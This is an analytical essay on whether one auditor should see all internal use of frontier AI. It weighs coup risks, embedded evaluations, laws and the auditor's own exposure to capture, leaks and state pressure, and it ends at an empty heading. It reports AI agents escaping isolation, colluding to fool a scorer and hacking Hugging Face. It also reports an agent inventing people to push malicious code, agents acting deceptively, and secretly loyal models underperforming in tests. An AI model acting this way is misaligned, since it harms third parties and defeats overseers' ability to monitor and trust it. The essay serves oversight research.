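# Giving one auditor sight of all internal use of frontier AI: capture, leaks and state pressure

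## What would a central auditor see, and why do people propose one?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also use them internally to write software, run research experiments, produce training data and monitor other models. This includes both products the public can buy and models the company has not released. A central auditor would be a single body, public or private, that could inspect internal use at every leading AI company. No such body exists. People propose one because they fear that a small group in control of the strongest models could use them to seize power over a state, and that nobody outside the company would notice in time. However, the auditor would know more about the leading AI companies than any competitor and nearly any official, which would give others a reason to buy, steal or commandeer its information.

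### Internal use

Suppose a company has finished training a model and plans to release it in three months. Meanwhile, an engineer has the model rewrite the code that controls who may copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Several hundred copies of the model are also working on its successor. Each copy proposes a change to the training method, tests it in a small training run, reads the results and starts again, mostly without a person watching. If the security code has a flaw, or if someone has told the copies to give the successor a hidden preference, people outside the company may not find out until much later.

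The example is close to current practice. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, describes companies using unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that its model Claude plays a very active role in designing the next Claude.

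The internal version of a model can differ a good deal from the public one. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can change experimental code or launch training runs. Public chatbots lack this access to the company's servers. Some employees may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request. Users complain about public chatbots, researchers probe them and journalists write about them, but internal use leaves no such evidence outside the company. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in it for checking them independently.

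*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines internal use as any use of AI models in a developer's own research, development and operations. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "internal deployment" for systems available only within the organisation that developed them. The wider definition suits an auditor better because, under the narrower one, a company could argue that a model was outside the auditor's scope once customers could buy a restricted version of it.

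### Logs, systems, staff and documents

The auditor's basic tool would be a log of who used which model, for what task, with which permissions and how much computing power. The entry for the security work in the example would list the engineer's name and role, the unreleased model, the task, the model's permission to edit the access-control code, and the computing time. It might also show whether a person reviewed the new code. For the copies working on the successor, the log would have to show which copy started which training run, and on whose instruction.

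Companies could also report in summary form. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest disclosing the kinds of task, how long models work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and the share of computing power that goes to models doing sensitive internal work. They also suggest disclosing prohibited uses and the approximate number and seniority of employees with access. Such figures can reveal research strategy, and rivals who learned that a company had shifted computing power towards internal use might do the same. They therefore suggest publishing high-level summaries and reserving the detail for regulators and trusted third parties, which is one reason people propose a confidential auditor. A monthly average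 can hide a single executive running a large private project, so an auditor looking for that would need the individual entries.

Even a full log contains only what the logging system records. Charnock and colleagues discuss reviews in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access like that of its employees. They distinguish access to infrastructure, personnel and documentation. With infrastructure access, an evaluator can directly test the monitoring systems, unreleased models and sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain AI agents) instead of relying on the company's description of them. Access to personnel means interviews, meetings and internal messaging channels, where an evaluator can learn about practices that nobody wrote down, although staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Documentation covers agent logs, incident reports, board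 minutes and the company's own safety assessments.

An auditor can find gaps in the log by comparing it with what staff remember. For example, staff may recall demonstrating a model on a day when the log shows no use of it. Evaluators who examined an incident at OpenAI in 2026 estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts.

### The argument from AI-enabled coups

The argument linking internal use to the seizure of power comes mainly from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on advanced AI instead of human supporters.

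Coup plotters have always needed human supporters. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup works by convincing the armed forces that it has already succeeded, since nobody wants to end up on the losing side. The new rulers then need the rest of society to keep working for them, and Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where widespread discontent led a military regime to hand power back. AI systems able to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove that dependence. Davidson thinks a coup might succeed if a tenth of these systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing in a crisis.

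The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. No AI-enabled coup has taken place, so the argument rests on the history of ordinary coups and on invented scenarios. Forethought identifies three risk factors: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. An auditor who could see internal use would help against all three, but much more against some than others.

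In one scenario of a loyal AI workforce, a company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want to add ethical limits, but management objects that these would harm productivity, and the system ends up willing to take legal steps that could later enable a coup. An auditor could watch this develop. Logs would show tasks passing from staff to AI systems, and permission records would show whose instructions those systems accept. The model specification, which sets out how a model should behave, would show whether one person's orders outrank the company's own rules.

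However, the auditor would not see how a military or ministry uses an AI system it has bought, because the buyer runs the system for its own purposes, outside the developer's internal use. This danger also does not depend on secrecy. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a president openly announces that AI systems across the executive branch will put presidential directives first. The media protest and officials resign, but deployment goes ahead.

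A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Forethought worries most that a chief executive will order an AI workforce to build this disposition into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until loyal systems reach the military. The best time to catch this is at the start, because training a model takes data, code and computing power, and each can leave records. An auditor might notice a training run that no project plan explains, find out whose account launched it, check whether the run fits that person's duties, and read the data and code. Forethought also proposes taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights straight after training and keeping it in several safe places. A later mismatch would show that someone had altered the model.

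The auditor could still miss secret loyalties. The log would not show a loyalty instilled before logging began, and if AI systems write or screen the log, they may share the loyalty. Legitimate research can also look the same as an attempt to instil one, since people who study hidden objectives may deliberately train models to have them. Forethought warns that auditors may fail because their AI tools are weaker than the company's, or because the company withholds training data and the inner workings of its models. A usage log can therefore provide leads on secret loyalties, but detecting them requires the deeper infrastructure access.

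Exclusive access is the danger that a log is best suited to detecting. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to shrink as costs rise and as automated research lets the front-runner pull away. Access may also narrow inside each project. A chief executive could demand an unrestricted and unmonitored model in the name of productivity, and a head of state could do so in the name of national security. A complete log would show this clearly, for example as a powerful model with only three users, who are using a large share of the company's computing power. The best argument for making the auditor central is that an auditor who sees every company could also tell when one had moved far ahead of the rest.

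The proposal's weak point is its reliance on a complete log. Someone with enough authority to demand unmonitored access may also have enough to keep it out of the log, so the log has to be outside senior executives' control. Misuse can also resemble ordinary work. For example, people look for software flaws both to repair them and to exploit them. Some patterns emerge only over many sessions, which is why Forethought wants companies to review logs over time and against each user's role. A secretly loyal model could also underperform in tests on its master's instruction, so the auditor would see who was using the model but underestimate its capabilities.

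These dangers reinforce one another. An executive with sole access to models that excel at AI research can use them to plant secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. Spotting exclusive access early may therefore prevent harm from the other dangers too.

### Power behind closed doors

Stix and colleagues raise a similar worry, based on the speed of progress. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that a given result needs a third of the computing power a year later. They then suppose that AI systems doing the research raise the yearly factor from 3 to 9. Since the square root of 9 is 3, a year of progress at the old pace would take six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it is a doubling, because the same progress takes half as long. A quarterly report would then cover what used to be six months of change.

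Gains of this kind come from software, so outsiders would not see a burst of data-centre construction, and Stix and colleagues conclude that there may be no "externally visible warning shots". In their example, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model and begin to use it for their own ends, deliberately or through slow drift. Corporate abuse usually requires subordinates and leaves a paper trail, but this kind might require few people and leave little evidence unless there were a log of how the model was used.

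Outsiders cannot say how likely any of this is. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant information gap about how companies deploy AI internally. That gap is a good reason to want an inspector, but it also makes it hard to estimate what the inspector would find. Their transparency proposal is also milder than a central auditor. Companies would share information about internal systems' capabilities, evaluations and safety measures with selected parties, including cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

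### Several recipients or one

Forethought goes further on what companies should share. It recommends transparency about who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power. In high-stakes settings such as AI research and the military, trusted outsiders should receive the information and the public should get a redacted version. Where full publication is too dangerous, the recipients should still include:

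- a significant number of the AI project's employees;
- officials in the executive branch of government;
- representatives in the legislature, with several people from all major parties;
- expert bodies, such as government AI safety institutes and independent auditing organisations.

Academics, allied countries, civil society and journalists should also receive the shared information where possible. Auditors need enough access to verify that this information is accurate and that the redactions are appropriate, so that people without technical training can rely on it.

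A single auditor that sees all internal use is a much narrower design than Forethought's, because it keeps the verifier but drops most of the other recipients of information. If an auditor in Forethought's scheme became untrustworthy, employees and opposition legislators could still challenge its account with their own information, whereas a sole auditor's account may be the only one. Forethought also strongly recommends against letting one actor alone have access to dangerous AI capabilities, though extending that warning from using models to knowing how they are used is a further step. The coup argument does not by itself support giving one auditor sole access to that knowledge, and it leaves open whether one auditor or several would be safer.

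### What the auditor may hold, and how it may fail

Capture means that an auditor serves the interests of those it audits instead of those it exists to protect. It can happen without bribery. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on a developer for future work or grow close to its staff. A leak is any unauthorised flow of audit information, whether through staff, theft or hacking. State pressure is a government's use of appointments, money, law or threats to steer an auditor or obtain its information.

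How much harm capture, leaks or state pressure would do depends on the auditor's powers. An auditor with only sight, the ability to inspect internal use, is already worth hacking. But it can warn only the people it is allowed to tell, and the public is unlikely to notice if it is captured.

The right to publish is a separate power. Charnock and colleagues set out options ranging from publishing nothing, to stating only that a review took place, to publishing a summary or a detailed report. Some agreements might let the company block the findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least quarterly, with evaluators having editorial control and companies having only a narrow right to redact. Publication puts outside pressure on a company, but a captured auditor can also use this right to issue false reassurance that people believe.

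The power to stop something, such as a training run or an executive's private project, is a separate power. Evaluators in Charnock and colleagues' scheme don't have it. They take serious concerns to a senior safety employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases perhaps to a government body, any of which may decline to act. An auditor that could halt work on its own authority would act faster, but it would also be a much more attractive target for capture, because whoever controlled it could halt one company's work while letting a competitor continue. Forethought would instead put the veto in contracts between AI companies and governments and in rules that require approval for certain dangerous developments.

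## How close are AI companies to having such an auditor?

By December 2026, outside evaluators had seen parts of internal use at a few companies, mostly for days or weeks at a time. They could publish their findings, subject to the companies' redactions, but they could not stop anything. Company heads and the White House have promised more, and several laws require some disclosure. None of this yet gives one body a continuous view of internal use at every leading company.

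### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The first test of the idea was small. With Anthropic's agreement, one staff member of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the company's internal monitoring. The monitoring is meant to catch harmful behaviour by AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper for the research institute GovAI, count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

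That is a lot for one person to find in three weeks, and it suggests that a company's own account of its monitoring is not enough. However, the evaluator was testing whether the monitors worked. Nobody was reading through what Anthropic's staff used the models for, which an auditor worried about a seizure of power would want to do.

The second embedded assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks AI agents to exploit known flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways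 to fool the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

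The evaluators had much narrower access than an employee would. They could not query the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The evaluators also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask the company for datasets. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The evaluators then expanded and revised their report. OpenAI cooperated, but a company that wanted to hide something could have refused to supply more than the first dataset.

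OpenAI and the evaluators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. There was reason to ask about all three, because OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that agents continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. Both matters were outside the scope of the investigation.

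Even the material within scope was too much for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the evaluators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The analysis agents made mistakes that the evaluators missed for some time, and METR could not rule out that these agents had deliberately misled it. The evaluators used about $400,000 in computing credit provided by OpenAI, which also raised the cap on their use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR took no payment, but the investigation depended on the audited company for its main tool and for how fast it could work. A central auditor reading logs from every company would have far more text to read, and would need AI models and computing power that none of those companies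 controlled.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It withheld some context about the main model's training and limited the report to thirty direct excerpts from agents' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred. METR could state whether a redaction mattered, and it reported that nothing important was missing except where noted. It also acknowledged a conflict, because the evaluators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

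According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the evaluators' 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account. The evaluators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking it was not part of their job.

### One evaluator, four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the nearest thing so far to a view across companies. In this pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered METR's questions about the AI agents they used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know how likely it was that these agents could start operating outside their developers' control. It found that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks, a finding it used again in the OpenAI investigation.

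An evaluator that asks four rival companies the same questions about the same month can make comparisons that none of them could make alone. It can see, for example, that one company reviews its agents' work much less than the others do. But the exercise covered only one month and depended on what the companies chose to provide. The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, did not take part. The questions also concerned agents that might escape control, so the exercise might have missed a model that faithfully carried out an executive's private project.

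The exercise also shows how one organization can build up knowledge of several companies without anyone planning it. In the first eight months of 2026, METR ran the Anthropic pilot, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, compared four companies and investigated OpenAI. It has probably seen more of the leading companies' internal AI use than any other outside body, although no law gives it that role.

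### Pledges of employee-like access

The Hugging Face incident led to larger promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of third-party evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both training processes and finished models to see whether the AI systems behave as intended. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

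Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues describe only Anthropic's commitment as ongoing. They report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no commitment. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and OpenAI had drawn up contract terms for evaluators.

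These pledges would replace visits lasting days with something closer to supervision. But each company can still choose its evaluators, negotiate their access and end the arrangement. Two companies could fully keep their pledges without sharing an evaluator, and then nobody could compare them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (through xAI) signed an accord on AI safety (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether the controls worked, and to have a board committee read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open turning these steps into law later. Duball,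 in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the arrangement as self-regulation.

The accord at first had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to some with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

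An auditor hired under the accord would check a company's controls, a narrower task than inspecting all its internal use. The auditor could find that the controls work as written even if they allow an executive to run an unmonitored model. The six companies may also hire six different auditors. If they all chose the same firm, that firm could gain a central position that no legislature had debated.

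The public may learn little about the government's role. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has told companies to report incidents. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements described in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026). In August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), so only selected companies would know the details.

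### What the law requires

Companies can't simply withdraw from laws as they can from pledges, but existing laws mostly require companies to report on themselves. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

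| Rule | Who receives information | What they see | How often | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | Public: the developer's safety framework. Office: summaries of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and incident reports | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets; incidents within 15 days | Public-records requests do not reach the summaries or incident reports |
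| New York RAISE Act | The public; state officials | Public: the safety framework. Officials: reports of critical safety incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | The framework is public; incident reports go to the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | The public; an auditor whom the developer retains | Public: the framework, including how the developer uses third parties. Auditor: evidence of compliance with the law | Audit once a year, from 2028 | The framework is public; the auditor works under contract to the developer |
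| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office; independent external evaluators | Office: the safety framework and reports on each model's risks. Evaluators: the models they test | Around a model's release, with later updates | The AI Office receives fuller documents than the public |

California's law comes closest to addressing internal use, but an official could read every summary and still not know who is using an unreleased model. New York's incident reports arrive quickly, but someone in the company must first recognise that an incident has happened, so a chief executive's secret project could go unreported.

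Illinois goes furthest towards an outside check. The clause that Charnock and colleagues quote requires the developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the law. The law also requires the developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An audit could show that a company follows its framework even if the framework includes few commitments about who may use the strongest models. Annual audits are also far apart, given that companies may use a model internally for only weeks or months before release. The EU Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models, but these tests reveal what a model can do more readily than who has been using it.

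### What the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan would add

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, which the publication Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant here because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

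If the same regulator placed evaluators in every leading company, and those evaluators could pool what they saw, the United States would have something close to a public central auditor. How close would depend largely on details such as whether the evaluators could read usage logs or only test models. The regulator would also have the power to block a model, so the body with the widest view of the companies could act on what it saw without persuading anyone else.

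Amodei proposed a similar law in November 2026. It would have five parts: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

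The waiting period would make access to internal use far more important, because a regulator could not enforce the wait without records of which model did what work and when. Enforcing such a law would therefore require at least part of the log that a central auditor would use, and that log would have to be trustworthy enough to support penalties. Amodei had already called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

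### Design choices and levels of assurance

Most of the pledges leave open the terms that determine how much any of these evaluators would see. Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern their work, what they may publish, and who they take serious concerns to.

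For the first choice, Charnock and colleagues recommend at least three subjects. Evaluators would check whether monitoring covers the important activity of internal agents and whether staff follow up its warnings. They would also test the restrictions on what agents may do, and look for deception and similar behaviour in models throughout development. These checks concern what AI systems might do against their developer's wishes. Good enough tests could expose a secret loyalty, but they would not directly show whether a person with legitimate access was using an obedient model to gain power. Charnock and colleagues say assessments should eventually cover more, including the security of model weights and compliance with any limits on the pace of development.

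Length and timing also matter for catching deliberate misuse. An assessment can be fixed, flexible or indefinite in length, and it can happen when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after an incident or without warning. The Anthropic pilot lasted a fixed three weeks. The OpenAI investigation followed an incident and grew from two days to six at the company's invitation. Neither was a surprise inspection, and people who know when evaluators will arrive can finish any misuse beforehand. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes.

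The terms of engagement cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, independence and legal protection. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A developer that refused a request for more access would have to give a specific reason. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have refused to let the evaluators query the model behind the attack, but would have had to justify each refusal of direct access to its infrastructure data. The paper also suggests using several evaluation organisations as assessments widen, if one lacks the expertise, which implies that a single auditor may not be enough.

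In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 was the best existing practice when the paper appeared in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

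The embedded assessments of 2026 moved towards level 2 in their access to non-public information, though not in their breadth. Level 2 might be a large improvement for ordinary safety failures, since most companies would rather find a broken monitor than hide it. In the coup scenarios, however, a chief executive or a small group is trying to deceive the auditor, so real assurance would require something like level 4. Brundage and colleagues also want competing auditors and a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so reaching the highest level would not by itself produce a central auditor.

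### How far this is from one auditor seeing everything

In 2026 the assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI together took about 33 person-days, with three five-day weeks at Anthropic and six days for each of three evaluators at OpenAI. Anthropic's newer arrangement alone should soon exceed that total. A central auditor would need a permanent team at every company, with direct access to systems and a way to compare the teams' findings.

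If one company's most powerful model now had only three users, California might receive a summary that did not mention them. An auditor under the White House accord could miss them if the company's controls allowed the arrangement. An embedded evaluator with employee-like access might notice if ordinary employees could see the access records, but would not know whether another company had a comparable model. METR's comparison of four companies could have addressed that question only for one month early in the year.

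The SAFE AI Act draft would come closest to closing these gaps, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, government evaluators might not be inside the companies until mid-2028.

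## What power does knowledge of all internal AI use give?

A central auditor that could read the usage logs, permission records and security tests of every leading AI company would have influence even if it could not order anyone to stop anything. People would act on what it told them, or on what they feared it might tell others. Some of that influence is the purpose of having an auditor, because a company that knows somebody will read its logs has a reason to behave well. But the same knowledge would be useful to a rival, a spy, a government or the auditor's own director.

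### Who leads, and who is easiest to rob

An auditor that ran the same tests on every company's unreleased models could work out that company A was eight months ahead of company B. That finding is short enough to leak in conversation, without anyone copying a document. Investors could trade on it, B could cut its safety testing to catch up, and a government could decide which company to court or take over. The finding would be most valuable when automated research was about to turn a small lead into a large one.

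An auditor who trades on the information is easier to catch than one who talks privately to a minister, because a financial regulator may spot a suspicious purchase but a private conversation would leave no trace. Brundage and colleagues note that many AI experts own shares in AI companies, and they want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in a company they audit. The information would be worth much less to a buyer if many people already had it, as they would under Forethought's proposal.

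An auditor that tests security will also collect a list of unrepaired flaws. A foreign intelligence service or a criminal group with that list could go straight to the weakest company. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. To exploit a flaw, the thief would need the detailed findings before the company fixed it. The company's security staff might notice the break-in, but they would struggle to show that the thief had learned of the flaw from the auditor. Knowledge of a flaw becomes useless once the flaw is repaired, while embarrassing facts about people stay useful for much longer.

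### Names in the log

A log of internal AI use has to name each user if it is to expose an executive's private project. It might therefore also show a chief executive asking an unreleased model to plan redundancies, prepare for a lawsuit or explain an illness. Officials would appear less often, mainly if a company let a minister's adviser try an unreleased model or if its staff used one to help a politician's campaign.

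Political opponents and people suing the company would want these entries. So might an auditor's director who was about to ask a legislature for money. The director would need to search by name and read the requests themselves, since department totals would reveal little about any individual. The person searched for would have no way to notice, and others could notice only if the auditor logged its own searches and the director could not edit that log.

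### Disclosure, threats and silence

An auditor could damage a company by revealing true information selectively. Suppose companies A and B have both let staff switch off the monitoring of internal models, and the auditor reveals only A's lapse, a week before A bids for a government contract. B benefits, and A may suspect unfair treatment but cannot prove it because it has never seen B's records. To do this, the auditor would need damaging material on more than one company, and either a right to publish or a willing journalist.

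The director could threaten a company without publishing anything, just by mentioning to an executive that the auditor had found something. The executive would then have as much reason as the director to keep the conversation secret, so outsiders might see only the result, such as the company dropping its opposition to a bigger budget for the auditor.

For the coup scenarios, the auditor's silence is worse. If A's most powerful model has only three users and the auditor leaves this out of its report, the executive behind the arrangement can carry on while the public believes that somebody has checked. To do this, the auditor needs control only over its own report. Employees who knew about the model could expose the omission, but it would be hard to show that it was deliberate, because today's audits cannot rule out deception by the company and the auditor could plausibly claim that the company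 had fooled it too.

### Models handed over for testing

Testing can give an auditor the use of powerful models as well as information about them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, can switch off some of the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in July 2026 in which AI agents attempted a hacking challenge 122 times with access to the open internet. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

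Nobody at AISI told the agents to do this, so AISI did not abuse its access, but the incident shows what a trusted tester has at its disposal and how long misuse might go unnoticed. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team detected it on 28 July through general monitoring of data leaving its systems. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. A staff member who deliberately used a model to attack a rival's network would probably take more care to hide the attack.

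An auditor might also keep some of a model's abilities after the test ended. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that sending a model requests and reading its answers can be enough to extract training data or "distil" the model, which means training another model to imitate it. The developer is the most likely to notice, provided the model runs on its servers and it can see the requests. However, Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer cannot observe, so that it can't tailor its models to the tests. This would also prevent the developer from seeing an auditor misuse the model.

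### J. Edgar Hoover's files

J. Edgar Hoover, who headed the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972, is a well-documented example of an official gaining influence from files. *The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File* (Theoharis and Schipper, 1990) describes 164 folders, about 17,700 pages, that he kept in his own office. They held derogatory information on prominent Americans, including Eleanor Roosevelt, John F. Kennedy and the presidential candidate Adlai Stevenson, along with records of illegal break-ins and politically motivated investigations. Keeping these papers out of the FBI's main index made it harder for Congress, the Justice Department or the White House to find them.

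The Senate's Church Committee investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Its *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* describes how the White House used the FBI's files. An aide would ask for a "name check", a search for everything the FBI already held on a person. The FBI passed on old allegations without doing any new work to verify them. During the 1964 election, an aide to President Johnson requested checks on everyone in the Senate office of his opponent, Barry Goldwater, and the FBI reported on two of them. When seven senators criticised the bombing of North Vietnam in 1967, the White House requested and received a memorandum on what the files held about each senator.

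The FBI also routinely ran name checks on newly elected governors and members of Congress. The head of the division that kept the results said they were for "congressional liaison", which included winning over hostile members. Hale Boggs, the majority leader in the House of Representatives, said in 1971 that fear of surveillance could restrict politicians' freedom as effectively as surveillance itself. The Church Committee found that many in Congress believed the FBI held derogatory information on politicians, and that this belief was accurate.

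Much of the information was useful without any blackmail. In 1961 and 1962 the FBI tapped the phones of people lobbying over sugar imports and learned which members of Congress the lobbyists expected to win over. The FBI later judged that the taps had contributed heavily to helping the administration pass the law it wanted. In 1969 Hoover told President Nixon that Clark Clifford, a former defence secretary, was planning an article against Nixon's Vietnam policy, and White House aides began working out how to counter it.

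The Church Committee concluded that the FBI supplied such information regardless of which party was in power, and that doing so strengthened the Bureau's own position. It blamed both the officials who asked for the information and those who provided it. But TIME found no evidence that Truman was interested in the political memos Hoover sent to his White House.

The Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting in the Oval Office* shows how secrets can protect the people who hold them. In October 1971 Nixon wanted Hoover to leave but worried that Hoover might "pull down the temple with him", Nixon included. His adviser John Ehrlichman then mentioned William Sullivan, an FBI official who had carried out Nixon's secret wiretaps and had since lost his post. Sullivan had apparently gained bargaining power without making a threat. When Nixon asked whether Sullivan would betray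 them, Ehrlichman replied that it depended on how they treated him, and Nixon said they had better do something for him.

The secrets Hoover held were only part of the reason he stayed in office until he died the following May. Nixon also dreaded a Senate fight over a successor. In another conversation released by the Nixon Presidential Library, he told his attorney general that Hoover had talked about his support in Congress.

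Nobody can say exactly what Hoover knew, because his secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed a second set of office files after his death. According to *FBI*, a TIME article on his political spying, Gandy testified that the papers she destroyed at his house were mostly personal letters. But Theoharis and Schipper think the second set was probably even more sensitive than the one that survived. Eight folders that Hoover had moved out of the second set in 1971 all concerned official business, and one described how the FBI concealed his approval of illegal break-ins.

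### How far the comparison holds

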